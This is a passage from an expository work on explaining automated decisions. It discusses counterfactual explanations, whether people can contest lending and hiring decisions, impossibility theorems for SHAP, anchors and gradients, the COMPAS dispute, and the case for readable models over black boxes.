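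Testing would be a poor substitute for replication in Houston, because a copy of EVAAS would repeat any fault in its code. A teacher could see how her rating would change if one pupil had scored 71 instead of 41, but she would first have to suspect that score was wrong. The loan applicant would have a similar problem with a model of 652 features and only 50 queries. She would still need a list of the data the lender held about her, so that she could start with the entries she knew were wrong.

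## The proposal to explain by counterfactuals without opening the model

Stewart's test would let people find out what a model's decision would have been if their data had been different. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues proposed that organisations give everyone they score one such counterfactual, based on the smallest change in that person's data that would have altered the outcome. Organisations would do this for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even if a human had some part in them, without having to describe their models.

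The proposal was partly a compromise. Wachter and her co-authors knew that companies wanted to keep their models secret, and they doubted that anyone could convey the logic of a network with more than ten million parameters to people who can hold about seven items in working memory. But they argued that a person can act on an explanation without understanding how the model works.

### How to find the smallest change

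To find that an applicant who earns £30,000 would have needed £45,000, as in their loan example, software searches through altered versions of her data. Write x for her data, x′ for an altered version, f(x′) for the model's score for that version and y′ for the score she needed. The software looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ · [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first part is a penalty for missing the required score. The second is the distance between the altered version and the real applicant. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts, and the software raises it until the score is close enough to the target. The search resembles training a model, except that it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data instead.

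To measure distance, the software needs a common scale for pounds and years. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

Suppose this deviation is £10,000 for income and two years for time in a job. An extra £15,000 of income then counts as a change of 1.5, and four more years in the job count as a change of 2. If either change would secure the loan, the software reports the income change because it is smaller.

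Measuring distance this way tends to produce changes to only a few features, which keeps the explanation short. Wachter and colleagues tried several measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. When they used squared differences without putting the features on a common scale, the search produced impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the formula above, the search left the grade averages of all five example students unchanged. It changed only the exam score for the three white students, but changed both the exam score and race for the two black students.

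### Exactly true at one point

Suppose the lender tells the applicant who scored 590 that it would have approved her if she had owed $500 on her cards instead of $4,500. This statement is exactly true if the full model, which decided her case, gives the altered data a score of at least 600.

However, the lender has checked only one combination of values. The letter gives the applicant no information about a balance of $1,000, or about a balance of $500 combined with a new credit inquiry. It also leaves out her late payments, which lowered her score by 3 points. If the model were a simple scorecard, she could guess that owing a little less would help a little, but she can't safely guess that when features interact.

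The network's predictions about the law students depended on race, but only the black students' counterfactuals showed this. A white student's counterfactual would have mentioned only the exam. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

They still claim that counterfactuals serve all three of their aims. The applicant who earns £30,000 learns that her income mattered, which helps her understand the decision. If the lender recorded her income wrongly, she has grounds to contest the decision. The GDPR already lets people correct their data, but without knowing which data mattered, they might have to check tens of thousands of entries. And if she expects a pay rise, she can judge whether to apply again.

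### Four assumptions behind the advice

Barocas and colleagues argue that such advice depends on four hidden assumptions, which also affect the principal reasons that American lenders give.

One assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she needs to earn $5,000 more. If she waits for a raise, she will have been in her job longer by the time it comes, so a smaller raise might be enough. Six more months in the job might even qualify her without a raise, in which case doing gruelling work during those months to earn one would not improve her chances of getting the loan.

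Explaining by counterfactuals also assumes that the lender's data provide a fair scale for comparing features. On one lender's data, $5,000 of income might count as much as a year in the job, while on another's it might take $10,000. Suppose an applicant could qualify by earning $8,000 more or by staying in her job one more year. The first lender would count the raise as the larger change and advise her to stay, and the second would advise her to earn more. Neither calculation accounts for which change would be easier for her.

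The advice may also affect the rest of the applicant's life. If she wants to change jobs for better health insurance, she would probably be unwise to stay just because a lender recommended a longer period of employment. But if the letter doesn't mention length of employment, she might raise her income and pay off her debts as advised, change jobs for the insurance, and be refused again because of a feature she didn't know the lender considered.

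Finally, the model has to be stable, and moving towards the target has to help. Lenders retrain their models, for example after a recession, so the advice can go out of date while the applicant is following it. A model might also favour people who have been in their job for two to four years over those who have stayed for five or more, so an applicant who waited too long could lose that advantage.

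Lenders can fix some of these problems. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise the loan by contract to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period, which would protect the applicant if the model changed. Lenders can also restrict a model so that a feature always moves the score in the same direction, as the Wells Fargo researchers did. But neither solution helps a lender determine how hard a change would be for a particular applicant.

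### The power to choose the explanation

To find that out, the lender would have to ask about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her privacy to give advice that respects her choices. If it doesn't ask, it has to assume what suits her.

The lender can also choose an explanation that suits itself. Approval could mean a loan at any of several interest rates, and the lender could report the change that leads to the most profitable one. A borrower who would accept only a cheap loan would not learn how to get one. Requiring lenders to report the smallest change would limit this freedom but not remove it, because they would still choose the target outcome and the scale for measuring changes.

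Governments can use this power in decisions about more than money. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk imagines a child protection agency that uses an algorithm to assess risk and tells parents what they must change to keep their child. They might have to arrive on time for appointments, give up alcohol or move to a new home. Parents would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them.

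Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual lets a person achieve more, but argues that it also gives whoever selects it power over her. Human officials make similar demands of parents, who can at least argue with them. Pamuk also objects that counterfactuals make individuals responsible for the outcome. They direct attention to what the person should change and away from whether the system judged her correctly.

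### Whether a counterfactual can show that a decision was wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examine the claim that counterfactuals help people contest decisions. They object that Wachter and colleagues never established when a challenge based on a counterfactual should succeed. To address this, Freiesleben and colleagues define when a decision is wrong by the organisation's own standards.

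Suppose a lender approves anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Among people with the same true data as one applicant, 90% repay, but the lender's model puts her chance at 70% and the lender refuses her. The refusal breaks the lender's rule, so Freiesleben and colleagues call it epistemically contestable. If only 75% of people with her data repaid, the refusal would follow the rule. But she might still be someone who would have repaid, and the purpose of the rule is to lend to people who will repay. In that case, the refusal would be normatively contestable.

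The table lists these two levels and two weaker ones, which concern only errors about people with similar data. The strongest grounds for reversing a decision come first.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Evidence about her that the model did not consider |
| Epistemically contestable | The lender refused someone whose true data meet its own standard | Wrong feature values, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
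| Somewhere contestable | The model leads to a wrong decision about someone with similar data | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model misjudges the risk of someone with similar data | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactuals, anchors and LIME, when combined with correct human intuitions, establish only the two lower levels. For counterfactuals, the intuition is that very similar people should receive the same decision. A counterfactual describes someone very similar to the applicant who would have received a different decision. If both deserved the same decision, the model must have been wrong about one of them, but the applicant can't tell which.

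The lender's mistake may well have been about the other person. Suppose the lender approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, and its model doubles the true chance for people with poor prospects. The lender refuses an applicant whose true chance is 20%, because the model estimates it at 40%. It would approve a similar person whose true chance is 26%, because the model estimates it at 52%. The applicant is right that the lender should treat them alike, but it should refuse them both, since each has a true chance below 50%.

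A LIME explanation might conflict with the intuition that a higher income should never count against an applicant. If the intuition is correct and LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, the model must misjudge the risk in at least one nearby case, though every nearby decision could still be right. An anchor can conflict with a correct belief that certain facts are enough for approval. If enough nearby cases meet both the anchor's rule and the believed rule, the model must be wrong about at least one of them, though not necessarily about the applicant.

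A counterfactual can make a refusal look very suspicious. Using German credit records, Freiesleben and colleagues found a refused applicant whom a model would have approved for a slightly larger loan, of 1,382 instead of 1,344. The case was extreme because they had searched all the refused applicants for the one with the closest counterfactual, and had let the model, a decision tree, grow without limit. The tree's accuracy was 68%, worse than approving everyone, since 70% of the borrowers in the data were good risks. The counterfactual is good evidence that the tree was a poor model, but it doesn't establish that this applicant deserved a loan.

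The proofs do not rule out the main way Wachter and colleagues expected people to contest decisions. They cover conflicts between an explanation and a rule of thumb about how decisions should work, but an applicant also knows facts about herself. If the lender tells her that an income of £45,000 would have been enough and she already earns that much, she knows its record of her income is wrong.

### Evidence that could overturn a decision

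Freiesleben and colleagues count such data errors among three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. For example, the applicant whose file shows one year in her job instead of twelve could prove the correct figure and have the lender run the model again. If her score then reached 600, the lender could defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. To make this case, she would need to see her data and try other values, much as Stewart proposes.

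Conflicting predictions are another kind of evidence. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as which random numbers to start from. Different choices can produce models that are equally good overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

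Freiesleben and colleagues want an organisation to tell a person how much such models disagree about that person's case. The organisation should draw the models at random, without looking at the person's data, so that it can't choose a set that agrees with its decision.

This is better evidence for reviewing a decision than for reversing it. The guaranteed chance of error is the smaller of the two shares, so it can never exceed 50% and can't show on its own that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. Agreement between the models doesn't prove that they are right either, since they all learned from the same data and may share its faults.

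People can also present evidence that the model didn't use. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts of an essay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if predictions make the best possible use of the available information, adding information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

Organisations rarely have a model that can use whatever evidence people send, so the applicant would have to persuade someone that her evidence raises her chance of repaying enough to matter. The theorem also assumes that the extra information is available for everyone, but applicants are likely to send only what helps them.

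Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to receive or submit these kinds of evidence. They admit that training extra models and answering every submission could be expensive. They also question whether an organisation should automate its decisions at all if it can't give people enough support to contest them.

### When a counterfactual is enough to start a review

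Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, take a more favourable view of counterfactuals, partly because they require only enough evidence to trigger a review of a decision, not enough to overturn it. They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues mostly leave aside to concentrate on prediction errors.

Suppose an employer's model rejected an applicant, Kenji, but would have selected him if he had been white and everything else had stayed the same. Huang and Grote argue that this counterfactual is enough for Kenji to demand a review. Perhaps one more year of experience would also have got him the job, and the software counts that as the smaller change. They argue that he should still be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, because the employer had no right to use race and any measure of the smallest change is open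 to dispute.

A counterfactual can also point someone to evidence that the model didn't account for. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that the risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and iron deficiency can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue may not apply to him. The counterfactual helps him find this weakness in the prediction, but only if he has some medical knowledge.

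Huang and Grote are much less optimistic that people will receive the counterfactual they need. An applicant might still be rejected if she were white or if she were a man, but accepted if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, the employer would have to test combinations of features as well as single ones. With five forbidden features and only one alternative value for each, the employer would have 31 changes to test.

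Counterfactuals are also an unreliable way to find mistakes in data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has wrongly recorded her debts as too high relative to her income. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the mistake, but the bank might send her an equally true one about something else. The bank could more simply show Aisha her record and ask whether it is correct.

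Huang and Grote, like Stewart, would let each person ask the model a limited number of questions. They would also add help from a case worker who knew the model and the law. They think the limit is necessary because many answers together could expose private data or allow someone to reconstruct the model. They leave open how much expense and disclosure would be acceptable.

### Recourse and contesting need different counterfactuals

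The features useful for recourse are those a person can change, but the grounds for contesting a decision are often features she can't change, such as race, sex or age. Software that leaves out such features to keep its advice practical may hide evidence of discrimination. Barocas and colleagues add that people may then wrongly believe the decision depended on things under their control.

A counterfactual can be adequate for recourse even though it leaves out almost all of the model, because the applicant only needs a way to get a better decision. The lender should give her several realistic options, tell her which other features must not get worse, and promise to honour the offer long enough for her to act on it. Without that promise, the letter about her card balance describes only what the model would have decided on the day of the refusal.

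A single counterfactual chosen by the lender is usually not enough to help an applicant contest a decision. It can justify a review if it names a forbidden feature or happens to expose a mistake, but the lender has little reason to choose one that does. The applicant would have a much better chance if she could see her data and choose which changes to test. Otherwise, an applicant whose file lists the wrong number of years in her job might learn only that she would have been approved with a card balance of $500. She could pay off $4,000 to get a loan she should already have had, and the mistake would still be in her file.

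## A proof about what a local explanation reveals of a complex model

The letter about the $500 card balance is true of one combination of values, so someone who owes $800 has to guess whether it applies to her. People also generalize from other kinds of explanation. A borrower who reads that card use lowered her score by 4 points assumes that using her cards less would help, and a lawyer with a hundred refusal letters hopes to learn how the lender treats people in general. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked when an explanation of one decision justifies any conclusion about other cases. They proved that, for complex models, the most common explanation methods usually justify none unless the recipient also knows something about the model as a whole.

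Bordt and colleagues had argued, largely from examples, that a lender can pick the explanation that suits it. The new result holds even if the lender is honest and its software calculates every explanation exactly.

### What counts as information

Suppose an applicant knows what type of model the lender uses but not which particular one. For example, she may know that it is a decision tree, which sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. At first, the model could be any decision tree. Once she learns her own score, she can rule out every tree that would have given her a different one. The explanation then lets her rule out every remaining tree that would have produced a different explanation.

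Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if this last step rules out some pattern of scores for other people. Suppose the trees that fit the applicant's own score allow four patterns for two other applicants, Ben and Carla: both approved, both refused, only Ben approved or only Carla approved. If every tree that also fits the explanation refuses Carla, the explanation is informative because it rules out two of the four patterns. If the explanation rules out thousands of trees but leaves at least one for each pattern, the applicant has learned nothing about how the lender treats Ben and Carla.

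The formal definition replaces Ben and Carla with a random group of applicants. An explanation is informative if there is a probability above zero that it rules out a pattern that was previously possible for the group. It is uninformative if, for practically every group of any size, it rules out none of the previously possible patterns.

Ruling out some models is a weak test of an explanation, because almost every explanation does it. A decision tree's score changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero nearly everywhere. An applicant who learns that the slope is zero at her values can rule out trees with a jump exactly there. But a tree with a jump very slightly away from her values could treat everyone else the same way as a tree she has ruled out.

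An explanation can also be perfectly faithful but uninformative. If a lender explained a score of 590 by repeating that the score was 590, the explanation would be true, but the applicant would learn nothing from it.

### What the theorems cover

The table gives the main results. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions it asks about anyone.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
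|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score at the applicant's values (gradient) | Any smooth function, even one with limited steepness | The slope also changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP shares | A tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | The model is a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual: some change that reverses the decision | A tree of any depth or any continuous function | The tree has limited depth, or the function has limited steepness and the lender reports the new score |
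| Counterfactual: the smallest such change | – | The model is a tree of any depth or any continuous function |

The negative results hold because a flexible enough model can match the explanation on a tiny part of the range of possible applicants and do anything elsewhere. For example, a rule might classify people with a FICO score of 649 or less as bad risks, with exceptions for 5% of them. For any thousand people with such scores, a deep tree could put each person in a separate tiny exception, and together these exceptions would use up almost none of the 5%. None of the thousand can therefore be sure that the rule applies to her.

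The SHAP theorem concerns the version of SHAP that Chen and colleagues recommend for refused borrowers. The share it assigns to each feature depends only on the model's average score and its scores for people, mostly artificial, who exactly match the applicant on at least one feature. If features vary continuously, a second applicant chosen at random will almost never match the first on any of them. A deep tree could therefore give the second applicant any score, and adjust the scores of other non-matching people to keep the average the same, without changing the first applicant's explanation.

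A refused applicant learns more from a counterfactual if the lender reports the closest point that the model would approve, rather than just any such point. Any approved point shows her the decision for one altered version of herself, but a flexible model could still refuse everyone around that point. If the point is the closest one, she also learns that the model refuses everyone nearer to her.

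Wachter and colleagues proposed reporting the smallest change, but practical software searches by rules of thumb and can't guarantee that it has found it. Reporting the smallest change to any single feature isn't enough either, because that search covers only people who match the applicant in every other respect, and real applicants practically never do. Even if the software did find the smallest change overall, the applicant would learn mainly about refusals. She would know that smaller changes would have failed, but not whether she would still get the loan if she slightly missed the target.

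### When a slope settles another case

Suppose a model approves anyone with a score of 0 or more and gives one applicant a score of −1. The lender explains that, at her current card balance, her score rises at a rate of 2 points per $1,000 reduction in the balance. Would the model approve someone who owes $1,000 less and is otherwise identical?

The slope is only the rate of change at the applicant's exact balance. If the score followed a straight line, the other person would score −1 + 2 = 1 and get the loan. But if the score can curve freely, it could start falling after the first dollar, so the applicant can't infer anything about the other person's score from the slope. Limiting the steepness doesn't help. If the score could never change by more than 3 per $1,000, the other person's score would be between −4 and 2, but the applicant could work that out without the explanation.

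Now suppose the lender also guarantees that the slope never changes by more than 1 per $1,000. In mathematical terms, the second derivative never exceeds 1 in size. In the worst case, the slope falls steadily from 2 to 1 over the $1,000, and the other person's score is

−1 + 2 − ½ = 0.5

This is above 0, so approval is certain. More generally, if the second derivative never exceeds β, someone who owes t thousand dollars less scores at least

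−1 + 2t − ½βt²

With β = 1, this guarantees approval for anyone who owes between about $590 and $3,410 less and is otherwise identical. With β = 3, the formula never reaches 0, so the slope doesn't guarantee approval at any balance. The explanation would still count as informative, because it would rule out a score below −0.5 for the person who owes $1,000 less. Günther and colleagues accept that an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that this is far from sufficient, and they leave open how much information is enough.

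The lender only has to make this promise for people near the applicant, not for the whole model. An explanation is locally stable if it changes slowly among people within a stated distance of the applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that a slope is informative if the lender also states that distance and the explanation's maximum rate of change within it. In the example, a guarantee for people whose balances are within $1,000 of the applicant's would be enough.

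They conclude that an explanation becomes usable once the lender also guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable. In the 2025 version, they found it hard to imagine that current methods could be appropriate under the EU's AI Act without such a guarantee. A later version describes uninformative explanations as useful rules of thumb for exploring data or debugging code, but as a problem in high-risk uses where people rely on them.

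### An earlier theorem about SHAP

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, had already proved a limit on what people can infer from SHAP. They started with a question a borrower might ask: would a small increase in this feature raise or lower my score?

Suppose an applicant uses 70% of her card limit, and the lender compares her with someone who uses 30%. One model takes off 0.1 points for each percentage point above 30. Another takes off 0.3 points for each percentage point from 30 to 50, then gives back 0.1 for each percentage point above 50. Both take off 4 points at 70%, so card use has a share of −4 in both. If she cut her use to 60%, she would gain a point under the first model and lose one under the second.

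Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist if the type of model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are. Their theorem covers any method whose shares add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average, and which treats features separately when the model does. SHAP meets both conditions. For any share and any behaviour near the applicant, they can construct a model that has both. Someone who relies on the share therefore can't be guaranteed to do better than guessing. If she is guaranteed to be right at least 70% of the time when the true answer is "raise", she can't be guaranteed to be right more than 30% of the time when it is "lower".

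The theorem also means that a Shapley value near zero doesn't show that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers concluded from such values that certain entry criteria had no effect on the results for patient survival.

We might learn little about the models people train from a proof about every possible model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of which recorded credit approvals. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the shares predicted how the output changed. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not reliably.

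This doesn't contradict the FinRegLab study, in which SHAP did better than LIME on complex credit models. Blattner and colleagues improved four features together to see whether the refusal would be reversed, while Bilodeau and colleagues made small changes to one feature at a time. A method that compares the applicant with a distant reference group may suit the first task better than the second.

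The two theorems differ in scope. Bilodeau and colleagues deal with SHAP and similar methods, and with how the model behaves close to one person. Günther and colleagues include anchors and counterfactuals, consider any conclusion about other people's scores, and identify conditions under which each method becomes informative. For slopes, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a slope is reliable for small enough changes, and Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative about other applicants if the model can bend freely. These results are consistent because a small enough change may be smaller than the gap between the applicant and the next person.

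### Which purposes survive

An explanation can describe one decision correctly and still be uninformative about others. Günther and colleagues in effect prove this for models that add up a separate contribution from each feature, where each contribution can depend on the feature's value in almost any way. For these models, SHAP recovers exactly how far each feature moved the applicant's score from the average. But a reader can't apply the result to other applicants, because they can't infer what card use contributes at 69% from what it contributes at 70%.

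The applicant who wants to know what counted against her can therefore still rely on a true list of features, and so can someone checking her file for errors, because neither has to infer anything about other cases.

A local explanation still allows some recourse. If the lender has promised to honour a target, an applicant who meets it doesn't need to know how the model treats other people, but one who narrowly misses it does. A list of each feature's share in the decision is a worse guide, since it doesn't even establish whether raising or lowering a feature would help.

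The proof most weakens arguments from one case to others. An applicant can't use her explanation to show that the lender would treat a similar person differently, and a regulator can't use it to establish a general practice. Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more doesn't solve the problem. Overlapping anchors are an exception, because together they might form a rule that always holds.

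However, their definition counts only certain conclusions. By that standard, if the model could be a tree of any depth, even a lender's decisions on a million people would reveal nothing about its decision on the next person. Regulators don't usually need certainty, and the decisions on a random sample of 1,000 applicants give a good estimate of how many women the lender refuses. Günther and colleagues leave to future research whether many explanations could support probable conclusions.

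The theorems also assume tabular data with continuous features, although Günther and colleagues expect many results to hold more widely. In credit files, thousands of people have exactly zero late payments, so the proof for SHAP doesn't apply directly. Another of their results, which is closer to this situation, shows that SHAP is informative if the model gives one score to everyone in the same cell of a fixed grid. But the proof uses a group with someone in every cell, and ten features with ten bands each make ten billion cells, so an explanation that is informative in this sense could still be useless to an applicant.

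The proof's legal consequences depend on what the law requires. Article 86 of the AI Act requires the "main elements of the decision taken", which a lender could state correctly without revealing anything about other decisions. The proof is a bigger problem for local explanations under the CJEU's standard, which covers the "principles actually applied", because a principle would normally apply to more than one person.

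### What a regulator could demand as a guarantee

A limit on a tree's depth is easy to check, but it has to be low. Günther and colleagues' proofs for such trees use a group large enough to occupy all the tree's endpoints. A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 endpoints, while one of depth 30 can have more than a billion. Many credit models add up hundreds of shallow trees, and the sum can be as complicated as one very deep tree.

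For a counterfactual, the lender could report the new score and a limit on how fast the score changes with the balance. Suppose a balance of $500 would give the applicant a score of 620, and a change of $100 never moves the score by more than 4 points. At $900 she would still score at least 604, above the cutoff of 600. This wouldn't work for models built from trees, because their scores jump. For those, the lender could give a rule without exceptions, such as a range of balances and incomes within which the model approves everyone.

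The one-way restriction that the Wells Fargo researchers placed on some features would also serve as a guarantee. If the score can never fall when someone owes less, approving an applicant who owes $500 implies approving an otherwise identical applicant who owes $300. If every feature had such a restriction, one approval would imply approval for everyone who was at least as good on every feature. Some lenders may find this the easiest guarantee to give, since the restriction did not reduce the Wells Fargo model's accuracy.

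Short lists of features need a different guarantee. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) calls an explanation stable if the model reaches the same result from the named features alone and continues to do so as others are added. If the letter naming card use and late payments met this standard, no fact about the applicant's job or credit history could turn the refusal into an approval. This is hard to guarantee for neural networks. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) proposes a softer version, which measures how often the result stays the same. It would be easier to meet but would allow exceptions, as a 95% anchor does.

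Regulators may find it more practical to ask for guarantees about the whole model than for a guarantee with every decision letter. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that software can efficiently compute certain guaranteed explanations of a model's general behaviour, though the equivalent for a single decision remains computationally hard. But according to *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026), a model that performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. A guarantee of limited steepness avoids this problem because it states only one fact about the model.

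A guarantee can also make direct testing reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a tester who wants to know whether a feature has any effect near the applicant. She tries n random values and sees whether the output moves by more than ε. If L is the maximum steepness and δ the largest change she tries, her chance of detecting a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a change of up to 5% and an effect of 1%, five runs give a 92% chance. She would need roughly 20,000 runs to test ten features in combination, but Stewart would allow each person only 50 queries.

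Someone also has to verify the guarantee, and this is hard for outsiders. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether users or an auditor can check explanations by pooling the ones they receive, along with the decisions, and looking for inconsistencies. When a model has many features, they may need an enormous number of queries to tell whether the lender made its explanations up. An examiner with access to the model could check a depth limit or a one-way restriction once, and the result would cover every letter the lender sent until it changed the model.

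## Replacing the model or accepting an honest simplification

A lender that can't guarantee how a complex model behaves could use a simpler one instead. Some computer scientists want this to be the rule for all high-stakes decisions. They worry about cases like COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its formula is secret, so outsiders had to infer it from the scores, and they disagreed about whether it depended on race.

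### Two readings of the COMPAS scores

The news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS in 2016. COMPAS scores are based on 137 questions, answered by defendants or filled in by staff from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, told the journalists that the factors included education and employment but kept the exact calculation secret.

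For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their reoffending over the next two years. They also fitted a simple formula to the scores, in effect a surrogate model of COMPAS. In it, being black raised a defendant's score even after they had allowed for factors such as age and criminal record. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, published on behalf of Northpointe, rejected the finding of racial bias and alleged errors including "misspecified regression models".

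Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, also disputed the formula, objecting that it assumed every extra year of age changed the score by the same amount. When they partly reconstructed COMPAS, its scores did not seem to follow this straight-line pattern, although its creator had indicated that they did. After they subtracted a curved age effect, the remaining score did not necessarily depend on race.

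An invented example shows how a wrong assumption about age can make a formula use race to explain a score that depends only on age. Suppose a score gives 9 points to anyone under 25 and 3 points to everyone else. Two black defendants, aged 20 and 40, score 9 and 3. Two white defendants, aged 30 and 40, score 3 each. The best-fitting formula that treats age as a straight line subtracts 0.24 points per year of age and adds 1.8 points for being black. It predicts 3.6 for the black 40-year-old and 1.8 for the white 40-year-old, although both score 3.

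Rudin and her co-authors did not prove that COMPAS ignores race, because they, like the journalists, didn't have its formula, and the age curve they subtracted was a hypothesis. But if the scores also fit an account in which race has no separate effect, the journalists' own formula isn't enough to establish how COMPAS works.

A score can still affect groups unequally without using race. In the example, the black defendants average 6 points and the white defendants 3. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age would be as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, which could be a reason to doubt either the definition or the practice of scoring people by age. A defendant who wants to contest his COMPAS score needs to know whether it counted his race or his youth, because each would call for a different objection.

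### Why a perfect surrogate would replace the model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposed that organisations use readable models from the start instead of trying to explain models nobody can read. A person can follow a readable model, such as a points table or a short list of rules, from the features to the result.

The main argument concerns surrogates, which are readable models that imitate complex ones. If a lender finds a surrogate that gives the same answer as its complex model for every applicant, it can use the surrogate to make the decisions and drop the complex model. Otherwise, any surrogate it uses will differ from the complex model for some applicants, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether she is one of them.

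This argument is much weaker against short explanations taken from the real model. The letter naming card use and late payments correctly reported two things that counted against the applicant, without claiming to reproduce the lender's decisions.

Even so, a readable model would make such letters more reliable. With a points table, the lender can look up how many points the applicant got for each feature instead of estimating the feature's effect with LIME or SHAP. The lender still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with, and the two methods the CFPB suggests can produce different letters from the same scorecard.

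Simplicity doesn't help if the model is secret. The model that selects French benefit claimants for fraud checks is reportedly a simple logistic regression, but claimants can't see it. Size can also be a problem. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, distinguishes models that people can take in all at once from those they can only inspect piece by piece. A points table with five features is in the first group, and one with 652 features would be in the second.

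### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Rudin's proposal may not require giving up accuracy. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and recommends always trying to build a readable model that is just as accurate. It criticizes most people who use machine learning for not trying. The field developed around low-stakes tasks such as online advertising, where a single mistake matters little.

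Credit data provide some support. In 2018 the scoring company FICO held a competition to build and explain a black-box model of home-equity borrowers. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model and found it about as accurate as the black boxes. The Wells Fargo researchers also lost no accuracy when they forced predicted risk to move in only one direction as each of six features increased, though their model was still complex.

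COMPAS may be more complex than it needs to be. Zerilli cites a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid, which found that a defendant's age and number of previous convictions could predict reoffending about as well as the whole system.

The FinRegLab study seems to contradict this, because its complex models ranked applicants by risk more accurately than its simple ones. But the complex models also used many more features, so the gap may come partly from the extra data. The study doesn't show how well a carefully built readable model would have done with the same information.

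When a readable model is still less accurate than a complex one, some applicants lose out. Suppose the complex model wrongly refuses 50 of every 1,000 people who would have repaid, and the best readable model wrongly refuses 60. Ten more people lose a loan they should have had, but everyone who is refused gets a clearer account of why. Some of the 60 could use that account to get the decision reversed, so the readable model might do less harm overall. That depends on how many of them would challenge the refusal, and on whether their cases contain a mistake they could find.

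In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) favour readable models for critical decisions where developers can build them. But they warn that an equally accurate simple model can be hard to find and sometimes may not exist, especially for images, text and other data that don't come in tables. They also say that developers of the leading models usually don't want to replace them with simpler ones, an obstacle that is more commercial than technical.

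Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that language models have made the choice unrealistic in many fields: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli would keep the language model but use it to extract facts rather than to reason. In a benefits case, it would extract facts such as income and residency from the claimant's documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of factors with explicit probabilities, would then draw the conclusion, using a structure experts had set out in advance. If the extracted facts didn't fit together, the network would prompt the language model to check them again.

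A claimant could challenge a particular link in the network, but if the language model had misread her documents in a way that looked consistent, she would find the error harder to challenge. Leonelli acknowledges that translating text into the network's categories is an unsolved problem. A lender whose data already come in a table avoids this problem and can still choose a readable model, as French agencies may have to if they want to fully automate a decision.

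### Surrogates as scientific idealisations

Other writers defend surrogates. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, answers the charge that they merely rationalise a decision after the fact. Critics argue that a surrogate can't provide much understanding because it calculates its answers differently from the real model and sometimes gets different answers. Fleisher accepts both faults but points out that good scientific models have them too.

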